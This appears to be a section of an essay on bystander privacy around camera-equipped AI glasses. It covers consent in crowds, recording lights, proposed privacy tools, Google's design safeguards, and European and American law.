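Accountability is the hardest protection to build in. Most people avoid staring at others on a train because they risk embarrassment, a complaint or a call to the police. An AI system has no reputation among the passengers to lose. Its wearer, owner or maker can answer for what it does, but only if bystanders can find out who that is. Even then, a fine issued two years later does not restrain behavior the way an immediate glare from another passenger does.

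The comparison also treats human observers too favourably. A man recording with a phone hidden in his bag is hard to notice, keeps the recording and may never be held accountable for it. The argument is therefore strongest against disguised devices that store footage or draw inferences from it, and much the same objection applies to a person spying with a hidden camera. It has little force against a door sensor that detects a body and keeps nothing, because such a sensor no more needs a passer-by's consent than a glance does.

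### Sixty answers to one question

Suppose a wearer does ask. If each person has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that everyone agrees is 0.9 multiplied by itself once for each person:

| People present | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 60 | 0.2% |

Each passenger in a carriage of 60 would need to be about 98.9% likely to say yes to give even a 50% chance that all of them agree. Asking them all would also take ten minutes at ten seconds per person, by which time some would have got off and others would have got on.

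In practice, people influence one another's answers, which makes unanimous consent somewhat more likely, but a wearer still can't count on it. Asking each person for permission therefore works for two people at a table but not on a crowded platform, where there has to be a rule, set in advance, for what wearers may do to people they haven't asked.

A default rule should not follow the majority alone. If the rule permits recording, about six of the 60 are recorded when they would have refused, whereas if it forbids recording, the other 54 lose very little because they had no interest in the video. The main conflict is between the wearer's benefit and the possible harm to the six, which can be severe if one of them is hiding from a violent former partner.

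One workable compromise is to ask permission only from the person who is the focus of the recording. Many of the café customers in Seattle cared most about whether they would be the focus. A tourist could then film a square without asking everyone in it, but would need permission to follow one person with the camera. If the device uses AI, the compromise also needs a limit on searching the footage later for faces in the background.

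Telling bystanders what a device is doing can partly make up for not asking their permission. O'Hagan and colleagues found that people wanted to know what a nearby headset was doing, especially when a stranger was wearing it or when nobody had asked for their consent beforehand. Asking for consent is impractical in a crowd, so good notice is more valuable there.

### The recording light

Most camera glasses rely on a small light on the frame to alert people nearby. When Facebook and Ray-Ban launched their first camera glasses in 2021, Irish and Italian regulators were concerned that the companies had not examined whether the light would work, according to ITPro's *Irish DPC threatens probe over Facebook's Ray-Ban smart glasses*.

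In the Chinese survey in *Mind the Gap*, only 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers considered such lights sufficient. These were the problems they identified:

| Problem with the light | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| Too small and easy to overlook | 41.6% | 43.1% |
| Invisible in bright surroundings | 38.6% | 34.1% |
| Meaningless to people who don't know it | 37.5% | 43.5% |
| Easy to cover on purpose | 41.3% | 30.6% |

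In practice, a light would probably satisfy fewer than 41.3% of bystanders, because the survey's introduction had explained the light to respondents. When asked about other kinds of notice, only 6.1% of bystanders and 18.5% of wearers thought a light alone was enough.

Sound was the most popular addition among bystanders, favoured by 71.7% of them and 58.6% of wearers. The two groups disagreed more about who should be responsible for telling bystanders. Phone notifications appealed to 41.3% of bystanders but only 24.6% of wearers, while 34.5% of bystanders and 59.7% of wearers chose having the wearer tell people. Wearers may like this option because it lets them decide whether to tell anyone, and few owners in the American survey said they always do.

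Some people disable the recording light. In October 2025, according to SmarterArticles, 404 Media reported on a hobbyist who charged $60 to alter Ray-Ban Meta glasses so that they recorded without it. The glasses could detect tape over the light, but the alteration changed the hardware. By July 2026, Meta was reportedly updating the glasses to switch off the camera if someone had tampered with the light. Such an update may stop casual offenders, but it doesn't help a bystander who mistakes a working light for reflected sunlight.

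### Twelve ways to notify, refuse or protect

For a second study in *Mind the Gap*, Wang and colleagues paired ten researchers or designers in human–computer interaction with ten users of camera glasses. In sessions of about two hours, the pairs examined descriptions and mock-ups of twelve privacy tools. Each person rated every tool from 1 to 7 for protection, convenience, transparency and social acceptability, then ranked the tools for public, semi-public and sensitive places.

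Wang and colleagues did not vary the size of a crowd, so the last column of this table follows from how each tool works.

| Tool | How it works | Likely effect of a crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of lights | Colours show video, AI use or live streaming | Other people's heads block the view |
| Sound alert | The glasses click or announce a recording | Noise drowns it, or people can't tell whose glasses made it |
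| Outward display | A screen on the glasses shows their status | Only people facing the wearer can read it |
| Broadcast to phones | Nearby phones receive a notice | Alerts multiply and don't point to the wearer |
| Gesture | An open palm refuses and a thumbs-up agrees | The camera may not see the hand, and neighbours may disagree |
| Worn marker | A code, beacon or infrared light means "do not record" | Bodies hide visible markers |
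| Broadcast preference | A phone app sends out its owner's wishes | The glasses must match each signal to the right person |
| Permission request | Bystanders allow or deny recording on their phones | Dozens of requests, and probably some refusals |
| Face blurring | Software hides the faces of people who have not agreed | More faces to find and more chances to miss one |
| Switch-off by place | Recording stops in sensitive areas | No direct effect |
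| Watermark | Each video carries the device's identity and the time | No direct effect, but a stranger must first find the video |
| Face matching | A platform tells registered people when they appear in an upload | It can notify many people, but only those who have handed over their faces |

Tools that require bystanders to do something work worst in a crowd. For public places, none of the ten users chose gestures, while 80% of participants chose the ring of lights. A researcher explained that more complex tools take too much effort when "there are just too many people". One user imagined having to negotiate with 100 visitors at a tourist site and missing the picture.

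The ring was popular even though most people in the survey considered lights inadequate. This may be because the ring is larger than current lights and its colours convey more information. The question was also different, and a person can think a tool is inadequate but still choose it as the most practical one available. The researchers trusted the ring less than the users did, rating it 3.9 compared with the users' 5.7.

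Wang and colleagues describe four trade-offs behind the ratings. The first, visibility versus disruption, affects every kind of notice. A subtle signal goes unnoticed, but one user called a loud announcement during a photograph "so awkward", and another would not buy glasses with an outward display because of how they looked. Of the four notice tools, broadcasting to phones scored highest for protection (5.05) but only 3.45 for social acceptability. Even a perfect notice would not solve a problem that one user raised: "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?"

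Tools for refusing recording give bystanders a say, but they also make bystanders carry a marker, install an app or raise a hand, even though the wearer created the problem. One user objected that gestures were "transferring the burden to the victim". Users rated permission requests high for protection (5.8) but very low for convenience (2.6). Such requests also exclude people without smartphones.

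Automatic tools spare bystanders this effort but reduce the wearer's freedom, a trade-off that Wang and colleagues call protection versus agency. Turning off recording automatically in certain places scored highest for protection, with 6.8 from researchers and 6.0 from users. But some participants considered glasses with compulsory limits "deliberately crippled products". Satellite positioning can't distinguish between floors of a building, so it might confuse a changing room with the shop above it.

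Blurring faces would drain the battery, and the software can miss some. If it found each face 98% of the time, it would find both faces in a pair 96% of the time but all 60 faces in a carriage only about 30% of the time (0.98^60). It would have many more chances to fail in a video. People in a crowd also would not know that the software had blurred them, so they could be just as uneasy as before.

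The last trade-off is between accountability and exposure, and it arises with tools for tracing a recording after it is made. A watermark that identifies the device is useful only if the owner registers under a real name, and one user would probably not buy glasses that required this. Face matching requires worried people to give a platform their face data, and a researcher called the resulting collection "an extremely dangerous dataset".

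None of the participants in this second study took part specifically as bystanders. Ten studied or designed technology and ten wore the glasses, so the convenience ratings mostly reflect how much a tool would inconvenience the wearer. A bystander who feared being traced might accept much more inconvenience for an effective way to refuse.

Wang and colleagues propose changing the protection with the setting. In their example, a jogger films in a park with glasses that at first only show a light, then blur faces as the park gets busier. This would provide automatic blurring where asking each person for permission is least practical. Nobody has built such a system yet, and to detect a crowd, the glasses would have to keep monitoring their surroundings, which itself means observing bystanders.

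### Google's safeguards

Google has adopted some of these ideas for glasses due to go on sale on 10 December 2026. In *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear*, Izadi (2026) announced an indicator light, face redaction and encrypted data. In *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the light is meant to come on when the wearer takes a photo or video for the gallery, and that sensors are meant to block the camera if someone covers or tampers with the light. When the wearer asks Gemini, Google's AI assistant, about a scene, the glasses are meant to redact bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image.

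The redaction applies only to questions for Gemini. Saved photos and videos still show faces, according to *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, a CNN report published by KSL. Google's design therefore limits what its own assistant can infer about a stranger but still lets the wearer film that stranger with the glasses' light on. The redaction would do little for the café customers in Seattle, who worried about embarrassing videos and being traced.

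Google also bans apps that use the camera to live stream on social media or identify faces in real time, and Izadi told CNN that the company has no plans for face recognition. A wearer could still upload a saved video to a third-party face-search service. Pogorelec cautions that the tamper detection and redaction are design intentions and advises organisations to test them before allowing the glasses near sensitive material.

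Wearers must also agree not to record people without permission, and Google may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks this term. Taken literally, the term would forbid filming a busy street, since a wearer could almost never get everyone's permission. Google will presumably enforce it only after complaints, to punish the worst behaviour, and bystanders can use it only if they find out who filmed them.

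Google is also studying phone alerts and location-based limits. Juston Payne, a Google product director, told CNN that alerts could flood people's phones. If 1% of people wore such glasses, a commuter who came near 2,000 people a day would get about 20 alerts. Payne also thought an alert could be "weirdly disempowering", because it leaves people wondering what to do next. The user in China raised nearly the same objection. Wearers might get around location-based limits by putting their phones in airplane mode.

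### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, including their images. It gives most duties to the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. On 13 October 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, set out how the GDPR applies to camera glasses.

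According to the EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), the GDPR does not apply to wearers while they use the glasses for a purely personal or household activity, such as sending a video only to a friend or relative. This household exemption ends if the wearer posts the video on a public account or films for work or politics. The wearer then becomes a controller and must inform the people in the video. Criminal and other laws may apply in either case.

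The exemption depends on how the wearer shares the footage, not on how many people appear in it. A wearer who films a packed platform and shows the video only to a sister may be exempt, but posting a clip of even one stranger is not exempt. The stranger's legal protection therefore depends on a decision the wearer may not make until that evening.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers recorders that run all day. The EDPB reads the exemption narrowly, citing a 2014 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice. In that case, František Ryneš had put up a security camera at his home that also filmed the public street, and the court held that this was not a purely household activity. Filming every street you walk down with a pendant is more like running that camera than taking a holiday photo, so a court could well deny the wearer the exemption.

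Companies cannot rely on the wearer's exemption. The EDPB says a company providing an AI assistant may be a controller when it analyses an image that includes other people to answer the wearer's question. Its press release adds that makers and service providers cannot transfer their obligations to users. If a wearer forgets to warn a carriage full of people, the company is still responsible for its own use of their images.

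Companies will struggle to base that use on consent. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, which comes close to the philosophers' conditions. According to SmarterArticles, the EDPB considers such consent difficult for a company to obtain from people who have no relationship with it, and invalid if obtained only after the recording. The main alternative is legitimate interest, which allows a company to use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The EDPB thinks this would be particularly hard to show for training AI on bystanders' images, because bystanders would not expect it.

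The EDPB wants recording to be obvious, through bright lights, sounds, spoken commands, phone notices or distinctive frames. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, had the same doubts about lights as the survey respondents. Its *Smart glasses* states that an indicator light alone does not meet the GDPR's duty to inform people and doesn't always show every function in use.

None of this creates new law. *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the statement does not bind any specific company and that regulators would still have to bring cases. The law may also become more permissive. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that member states back changes that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a basis for AI training and remove an unconditional right to object. That right was already hard for bystanders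 to use, because they would first have to learn that a company held their image.

Rules for particular places avoid some of these problems. The EDPB lists changing rooms, swimming pools, schools and medical facilities among the places where recording may be inappropriate or illegal, and mentions a proposal in Hamburg to ban smart glasses in pools and on public transport. Under a ban, bystanders don't have to signal refusal with a phone or a raised palm, however crowded the place is. On public transport, a ban would also help people who cannot easily leave. Its weakness is that staff have to tell smart glasses from ordinary ones.

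### American law

The United States has no privacy law as broad as the GDPR. People may generally photograph whatever they can see from a public place, although criminal laws forbid secretly filming someone's intimate parts. Stricter rules apply to measuring faces and recording conversations.

The strictest well-known rule on faces is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a private entity collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell them in writing and get a written release. The act does not count an ordinary photograph as a biometric identifier, so it separates taking a picture from analysing one, as bystanders do in surveys. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation is negligent and $5,000 if it is reckless or intentional. Scanning a carriage of 60 people without permission could cost a company between $60,000 and $300,000.

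Illinois in effect requires consent for face recognition, which is practically impossible to get from everyone in a crowd. That may be the right result, since a company that cannot ask everyone then cannot scan their faces. Texas also requires notice and consent before anyone captures a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose, but only its attorney general can sue. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle a case over face recognition in photographs. Many other states have no comparable law, so using the same glasses to identify bystanders could be legal there.

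Federal law generally lets people make audio recordings of conversations they take part in. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent for at least some conversations. A wearer whose glasses pick up two strangers talking is not part of that conversation, so the wearer cannot consent on their behalf.

Crowding can weaken this protection. California's rule covers only confidential conversations, and excludes those that the speakers should reasonably expect may be overheard. Two friends talking quietly on an empty platform have a stronger claim to protection than they would on a crowded one. But expecting someone nearby to catch a few words is different from expecting a device to transcribe all of them, and the older recording laws were not written with that difference in mind.

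### Street photography and assistive devices

Strict consent rules would also have drawbacks. If street photographers had to ask first, their subjects would pose, and many of the best-known pictures of city life would not exist. People who film police officers using force can't realistically wait for the officers to agree. A rule that protected every passer-by would also help those who most want to avoid a record of what they are doing.

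Blind users have a more basic objection, because they need a device to detect who is nearby before they can ask anyone for permission. Requiring permission for detection would make the device useless, including in crowds, where the user most needs help avoiding collisions. The EDPB recognises disability aid as a use of smart glasses. Soares reports that the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen accepts the potential benefits but says they do not exempt the devices from EU law.

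Both replies are good arguments against requiring consent for every image, but much weaker ones against requiring consent to identify strangers. A street photographer does not need the names of the people in the picture. A device can warn a blind user about a person two metres ahead without storing anything, and the sighted people in the corridor study readily accepted this. If the user also wants to know when a friend is approaching, the friend can agree in advance to be identified.

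Some cases remain difficult. A person with poor memory may need to record what a stranger tells them, such as directions or a doctor's instructions, and asking permission each time would mean disclosing the condition. A photograph that was harmless when published can be used to find the person in it once anybody can run a face search on it. The GDPR's allowances for journalism and art protect the photographer but do not stop a third party from searching the picture later. The freedom to take pictures in crowds will therefore be easier to defend if the law restricts face searches as well as cameras.
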